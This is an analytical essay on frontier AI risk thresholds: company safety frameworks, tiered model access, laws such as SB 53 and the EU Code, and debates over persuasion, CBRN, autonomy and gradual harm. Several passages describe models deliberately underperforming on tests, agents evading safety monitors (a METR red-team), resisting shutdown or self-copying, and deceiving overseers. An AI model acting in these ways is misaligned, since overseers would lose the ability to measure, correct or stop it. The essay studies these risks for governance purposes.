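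Only 27 days passed between the first warning and the release. In April 2025 *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had criticised the company for not having worked out how it would respond to a Critical model. OpenAI therefore had to settle much of its response while the release was pending. Its willingness to delay training is evidence that the threshold mattered, but nobody outside the company had agreed in advance how much protection would be enough.

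A rule about how a model is developed can also take effect too late, after the model already has the dangerous ability. OpenAI couldn't have known that Astra needed the strictest isolation during training until training had already made it very good at hacking.

Future models may make such judgements less reliable by deliberately doing badly on tests. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that GPT-6.2 Astra could do this undetected when researchers pushed it to evade its monitors. There was no sign that Astra had hidden its hacking ability, and its scores would be hard to explain if it had. The problem is more serious for a model that scores just below a threshold. Mowshowitz has this worry about the biology tests of Astra, a model that showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being tested.

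### One model, two kinds of access

A company can give some customers abilities that it withholds from others. On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model. Fable is for general use and has strong safeguards on hacking and biology. Mythos has fewer safeguards, and organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use it.

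This makes a false alarm less harmful, because a vaccine laboratory can keep using abilities that Anthropic withholds from the public. It also means Anthropic restricts hacking in practice, even though its policy has no threshold for it.

OpenAI made a similar division within Astra. It reserved the most advanced hacking work for a small group of testers and planned to admit more defenders later through its Daybreak Blue programme. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the company accepted that the limits would prevent some legitimate defensive work. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) shows that it also uses "trust-based access" for a life sciences model.

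How well this division works depends on the safeguards on the public version. On OpenAI's set of attempts to trick its models into helping with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. If someone made ten independent attempts, at least one would succeed about 59% of the time with Astra and more than 99% of the time with Sol. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI has other filters and can ban suspicious users, but an attacker who keeps trying may still succeed despite the much higher refusal rate.

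The division also doesn't help if somebody steals the model, because a thief could remove the safeguards. Most of the thresholds therefore call for better security as well as filters.

### What laws require

Laws mostly specify which dangers companies should consider and let the companies choose the thresholds. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI names four risks that developers of the most capable models should assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation. The code lists automated AI research only as an ability that could contribute to these risks, and it doesn't mention superintelligence.

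The Code is a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act, which is binding. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale in the EU and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The AI must contribute by giving "expert-level assistance" in making a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. "Expert-level" describes the quality of the help, whoever receives it. The law doesn't mention automated AI research or superintelligence.

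California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety policies, including how they set thresholds, and to follow them. OpenAI uses one document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, for both SB 53 and the European Code. Anthropic deals with such laws in documents separate from its own policy.

New York's RAISE Act addresses similar risks. The version that legislators passed in 2025 named the same four kinds of weapon, as well as crimes that an AI commits without meaningful human intervention, which could include hacking. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing to changes that brought it closer to SB 53. The act, which takes effect in January 2027, doesn't use superintelligence as a threshold either.

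The White House accord of September 2026 uses "Super Intelligence" in its title as the administration's name for AI in general. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that six companies agreed to set up safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. A company can take these steps regardless of what its models can do.

Bills pending in the US Congress in December 2026 would go further. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three proposals that would each create a federal regulator with the power to block dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, while the MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released. The SAFE AI Act, still a draft, would let the government limit how fast AI's abilities grow, which could directly restrict automated AI research.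 Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 bill defines superintelligence, but an AI of roughly human ability could meet its definition.

### Who decides where the thresholds are?

The main objection to company thresholds is that the companies can move them. Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them in 2026. On 14 May 2025, eight days before activating ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed the security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. The company said the biological danger came from many users getting round the filters, not from the few employees who might steal a model. That reason is plausible, but the timing shows how easily a company can change a standard just before having to meet it.

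The February 2026 revision was more important. Anthropic had previously promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. It now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and doesn't promise to follow those recommendations if other companies don't. It argues that if careful companies stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of development. OpenAI's policy similarly allows it to relax its requirements, under certain conditions, if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

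Each company's argument may be reasonable, but together they could leave no company bound by any commitment. Anthropic still promises to delay a model that could automate AI research if Anthropic has a clear lead, or if all its close competitors have strong safety measures that it hasn't yet matched. Neither promise requires a delay if several companies have similar capabilities and one of them is careless. Anthropic considers this situation likely enough to prepare for, although it says it would strongly consider pausing in cases the promises don't cover.

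Revisions aren't always self-serving. Early thresholds were partly guesses, and a company that could never correct them would waste effort on harmless models and might miss dangerous ones. Some of Anthropic's changes have also given outsiders more power. Since April 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, has been able to demand an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports and must approve the reviewers. But unless the Trust demands a review, Anthropic's policy requires one only when a model crosses the AI research threshold and the public report leaves out important information.

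Outside evaluators now see much more than they used to. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto their reports. In November OpenAI made agreements with METR and three other organisations, though it can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

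With this access, METR has already found several ways for an AI agent to avoid OpenAI's monitors (*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, 2026). It also found that one major type of training wasn't monitored at all when the tests began. OpenAI now monitors that training for its most capable models.

Evaluators can therefore make it much harder for a company to misreport what its models can do, but they can't make it choose a stricter threshold. If METR found that AI had tripled the pace of progress at both companies, Anthropic's model would have crossed Anthropic's threshold, while OpenAI's model would still be well short of the fivefold speed-up that OpenAI's threshold requires.

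## Should other abilities be on the list?

Companies decide which abilities get thresholds, as well as where the thresholds are, and they don't all choose the same ones. OpenAI gives explicit criteria in its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025. It tracks an ability if the risk it creates is:

- plausible, meaning that someone can identify a chain of events by which advanced AI would lead to severe harm
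- measurable, meaning that tests can closely track the potential for that harm
- severe, meaning that thousands of people could die or suffer grave injuries, or that the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars
- net new, meaning that the same attackers couldn't do the same thing, on the same scale and at the same cost, with the tools of 2021
- instantaneous or irremediable, meaning that people would feel the harm at once or would have no feasible way to prevent or repair it

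An ability has to meet all five. OpenAI can put one that doesn't into a research category, which it studies without setting thresholds.

The table's last column gives OpenAI's decision about each ability. OpenAI has published few judgments on the separate criteria. It calls automated AI research plausible, net new and potentially irremediable, and it says that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside classified settings. The other judgments in the table are the author's.

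| Ability | Plausible | Measurable | Severe | Net new | Instantaneous or irremediable | OpenAI's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Tracked |
| Virology | Yes | Partly | Yes | Unproven | Yes | Tracked |
| AI research | Yes | Partly | Yes, indirectly | Yes | Potentially | Tracked |
| Persuasion | Yes | Partly | Doubtful | Yes | Rarely | Dropped |
| Chemical weapons | Yes | Partly | Borderline | Unproven | Yes | Tracked with biology |
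| Nuclear weapons | Doubtful | Not in public | Yes | Doubtful | Yes | Research |
| Strategic planning | With other abilities | Poorly | With other abilities | Unclear | Unclear | No separate category |
| Autonomous survival | Yes | Partly | Possibly | Yes | Possibly | Research |
| Deceiving overseers | Yes | Partly | With other abilities | Yes | Possibly | Research |

Only hacking clearly meets all five criteria. Virology is weakest on "net new", because the one large laboratory trial didn't show that AI helped novices finish the work. Persuasion does better on that criterion than it might seem, because the criterion takes cost into account. A campaign could always send canvassers to argue with voters one at a time, but it could never afford to argue with ten million that way in a week. The case for leaving persuasion out therefore depends on how much harm it could do and how quickly.

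### The dispute over persuasion

OpenAI used to track persuasion. Under the first version of its framework, a model would have been rated Critical if it could convince almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their own interests. In April 2025 OpenAI dropped the category, without keeping it for research. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk.

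OpenAI explained that persuasion didn't fit its definition of severe harm, and that many of the problems need solutions from society, such as labels showing where a picture or video came from. It still banned the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigated influence operations. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz found this explanation unconvincing because a company can do its own part even if society also has to respond. Mowshowitz also reported a response from OpenAI's own model o3 that recommended restoring persuasion at least as a research category.

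Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction in September 2025, when it added a threshold for harmful manipulation (Google DeepMind, 2025). According to Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model crosses this threshold if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, in ways likely to cause severe harm. Google still calls the threshold exploratory. It expects the harm to arrive relatively slowly and thinks society could defend itself, so it recommends against security measures that would greatly hold back innovation.

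The European Union's Code of Practice includes harmful manipulation too, so OpenAI had to put it back in its *Frontier Governance Framework*. The framework lists election interference and other campaigns to manipulate public opinion, but it sets no levels of ability for them and says that monitoring a model after release may work better than testing it beforehand.

That is a good argument about campaigns run through ChatGPT, because a thousand fake accounts promoting the same candidate leave a pattern in OpenAI's records, whereas a test before release can only show that the model argues well. Monitoring is no use against somebody who runs an open-weight model privately. It may also fail if the model manipulates the people monitoring it.

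### How persuasive is AI?

Several large experiments in 2025 measured how much a conversation with AI changes people's minds. Francesco Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had basic facts about its opponent, such as age and political leaning, it was more persuasive in 64% of the cases where one side did better. Without those facts, it did about as well as a person.

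Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues ran a much larger study, in which almost 77,000 people in Britain discussed 707 political issues with 19 models. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions made it up to 27% more so. Using personal information about participants or a larger model mattered less. The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

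This is a problem for a policy that concentrates on the most advanced models, because somebody could train a weaker one to persuade. It also suggests that the models persuaded people largely by supplying many claims, some of them false, rather than through any mysterious hold over the listener.

Hause Lin and colleagues tested how chatbots that support a candidate affect voters. In the United States, a chatbot that supported Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, while one that supported Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposing voters by about 10 points.

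These are large effects for political persuasion, but they come from people who had agreed to take part and stayed until the end. A real campaign would first have to get voters to talk to its chatbot. Suppose 10% of voters do, and 2% of those switch from one of two candidates to the other. Then 0.2% of all voters have switched, which changes the margin between the candidates by 0.4 percentage points. That could decide a very close election, but the chatbot would still be far from able to convince almost anyone of anything.

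Changing someone's answer on a questionnaire is also easier than changing what they do. Google DeepMind (2026) therefore measured behaviour as well as attitudes in a study published in March. It randomly assigned people to an AI with explicit steering, an AI with less explicit steering, or a comparison group without AI. The study also distinguishes how well manipulation works from how often a model attempts it. A model that manipulates people well but only when asked is mainly dangerous if someone misuses it, while one that does so unprompted could harm ordinary users.

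Nobody has shown in an experiment that AI persuasion could do harm on the scale OpenAI requires, so it was reasonable for OpenAI to stop tracking persuasion alongside hacking and virology. Dropping it from the research categories is much harder to defend, because persuasion experiments mostly involve short conversations with strangers and provide little evidence about a model that somebody has trusted for years. Persuading one person who has the password to a power station can also matter more than persuading a million others.

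### Nuclear, chemical and radiological weapons

Nuclear weapons could kill more people than anything else in the table, but they usually rank below virology because knowledge isn't the main barrier to building them. OpenAI points out that basic information about their design is already public. Building one also takes classified expertise, specialised equipment and fissile material (the uranium or plutonium that sustains the explosion). An AI can't supply these, and other governments may notice the large facilities needed to produce the material. A state with such facilities could benefit from an AI's advice, but it probably has nuclear engineers already.

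OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to its research categories in 2025, partly because proper tests would involve secrets that only governments can handle. A private company might not know which of a model's answers were dangerous. Governments are therefore the natural testers, and the public may never see the best evidence.

Radiological weapons spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. This material is easier to find than fissile material because hospitals and factories use some of it, but the main effects would probably be contamination and panic rather than thousands of deaths. OpenAI expects nuclear weapons to cause substantially more severe harm and gives them priority.

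Chemical weapons are a harder case. They need less equipment than nuclear weapons, but they don't spread like a virus. Aum Shinrikyo's attack on the Tokyo subway killed far fewer people than the thousands in OpenAI's definition, but a similar attack could well exceed the much lower threshold in California's SB 53. Whether chemical weapons belong on the list can therefore depend on how many deaths count as a catastrophe.

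Many lists, including those in Google's framework, the European Code and SB 53, avoid these distinctions by using a single category, CBRN, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. This suits a law, because legislators don't have to predict which weapon AI will help with most. Companies can also use many of the same filters and customer checks for all four. But a good result for the whole category may be weak evidence about some of its parts. OpenAI combines chemical and biological threats in one category, but gives priority to the biology tests and uses them as indicators for both, so it might miss a model that is unusually good at chemistry and mediocre at biology.

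### Planning, survival and deception

Strategic planning is one of the superpowers Bostrom listed, and it would make almost every other ability more dangerous. A model that finds flaws in software can do much more with them if it can also plan a six-month campaign. But planning does little harm by itself, and companies want it in any agent that books travel or manages a project. It is also hard to test at the highest level, because a general or a prime minister makes only a few major strategic decisions, and luck affects how they turn out.

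OpenAI instead has a research category for long-range autonomy, the ability to take enough steps without human direction to cause severe harm, for example by carrying out a complete cyberattack. This seems a better choice than planning in general because it focuses on whether the model can finish something dangerous rather than on whether it is a great strategist.

Autonomous survival means that an AI can keep itself running, copy itself, resist shutdown and acquire the money or computers it needs. OpenAI's definition excludes anything that relies on an ability OpenAI already tracks. This avoids counting the same danger twice, but it leaves little in the category, because the obvious way for an AI to get onto other people's computers is to hack them. An AI could also earn money honestly and rent a server, which would make it hard to get rid of but not necessarily harmful.

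The ability to deceive overseers differs from other abilities because it makes the tests for them less reliable. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model has some dangerous ability, and a test detects the ability 95% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 0.6%. If a dangerous model would successfully hide its ability half the time, the chance after a pass would instead be 5.5%, about ten times as high.

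For this reason, deception deserves attention even though it doesn't meet OpenAI's criteria by itself. OpenAI has research categories for models that undermine their safeguards and for models that deliberately do badly on tests. If a model does badly on purpose, OpenAI plans to find a test that overcomes this or assume a cautiously high score. A model reaches Google's level for stealth and situational awareness when it understands its surroundings and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out a significant loss of human control. Google then reassesses the risk periodically, including from models it uses only internally.

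OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* combines autonomy and deception under "loss of control". At the top level, a model surpasses the world's leading experts in a wide range of complex projects, works alone for long periods and can reliably hide its attempts to evade control. The first condition is close to a definition of superintelligence. Companies rarely treat superiority over the best human experts as a sign of danger, as OpenAI does here, although it describes most of these levels as exploratory.

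### What about gradual harm?

A list focused on sudden catastrophes may miss harm that builds up slowly. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) argues that fears of malicious superintelligence and killer robots have overshadowed AI's political and economic risks. Carvalho, an Oxford economist, thinks AI could differ from earlier automation because it automates mental work, spreads easily around the world, has uses in every industry and matters to national security. AI might produce abundance and unprecedented freedom, but its owners might also need other people much less than employers and governments do now.

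Growing dependence is another example. If an organisation lets AI take over a tenth of its remaining skilled work each year and doesn't replace the people who leave, it will have about 35% of its experts after ten years and 12% after twenty. No single year looks like a disaster, but by then the organisation may be unable to check the AI's work or manage without it.

One reply is that people can correct slow harm as it happens. Voters can change the law, regulators can break up a monopoly, and a hospital can start training staff again, but measures like these can't stop a virus. A threshold for models may also be the wrong tool for slow harm. Power can become concentrated because one company owns most of the chips, even if its model is no better than anyone else's. To detect this, a government would need to measure markets and institutions as well as models.

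This reply assumes that people keep the power to correct the problem, but concentrated power could take that away. A slow loss of power that nobody could reverse would still meet OpenAI's last criterion, which requires a harm to be instantaneous *or* irremediable. It would be much less likely to meet the requirement that tests of the model can measure the risk. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* says the company doesn't want power concentrated among a few companies, governments or individuals, but the *Preparedness Framework* has no category for this risk.

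### Who benefits from talk of superintelligence?

A more political criticism is that talk of superintelligence serves the people who build AI. James O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities at University College Cork, makes this case in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, an essay published in the magazine Noema in December 2025. He points out that the loudest warnings come from people such as Sam Altman and Elon Musk, whose companies are racing to build what they warn about. He argues that the warnings make them seem indispensable, justify huge investments and make ordinary regulation look trivial. Each company can also claim that it has to hurry because its rivals would be less careful.

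He argues that people AI already harms get less attention. His examples include warehouse workers whose movements an algorithm dictates, and poorly paid workers traumatized by viewing violent material so that AI can learn to filter it. He also thinks governments have followed the companies' priorities, and cites a US executive order that put its strongest obligations on the developers of very large models. President Trump had revoked that order in January 2025.

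Part of the answer is that a warning can be both self-serving and true. Turing and Good worried about machines surpassing people long before anyone could make money from saying so. O'Sullivan accepts that work on long-term risk clarified questions of control. He also suggests requiring developers to demonstrate safety before release and limiting the most dangerous research through international agreements. Many people who worry about superintelligence would welcome these measures.

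His criticism applies better to superintelligence than to the particular abilities on the list. He contrasts actual suffering with a theoretical machine, but AI models broke into organisations' computers within a year of the essay. A hospital that loses its records to an AI-assisted attack suffers actual harm too. Governments can protect warehouse workers and test models for hacking at the same time, but their money and attention are limited, and O'Sullivan is right that somebody chooses how to divide them.

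On 30 November 2026, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but insisted that it is imperative to keep building smarter AI. Downes (2026), who writes about technology and education, quotes the proposal in a piece with the same title. It calls for "evolving limits", with proof of sufficient safeguards before AI passes each new threshold. Downes considers this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

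That worry is fair for any limit that the people who set it can change. But the proposal would constrain OpenAI if an outside body set the limits and could stop a training run. OpenAI's support for or opposition to a specific bill creating such a body would be better evidence of its motives than the proposal's wording.

### Is the list too long?

Each ability added to the list also makes false alarms more likely. Suppose each test has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm about a harmless model, independently of the others. With three tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14%. With nine, one for each row of the table, it is 37%. Companies that keep investigating false alarms may start to take real ones less seriously. OpenAI says it set a high threshold for severe harm so that the worst risks would get the attention they deserve.

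The list could be cut to AI research alone, since an AI that could do it might soon produce all the other abilities. Google's framework gives this view some support. It says that someone with such a model and enough computing power could quickly reach abilities "much more powerful" than the others on its list. Google therefore recommends its strictest security for a model that can fully automate AI research, well above what it recommends for hacking, manipulation or CBRN weapons.

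But the other abilities can emerge before AI research is automated. Astra reached the Critical threshold for hacking before any model that OpenAI had released reached even the lower threshold for AI research, so a company that tracked only its models' ability to do AI research would have had no reason to pause.
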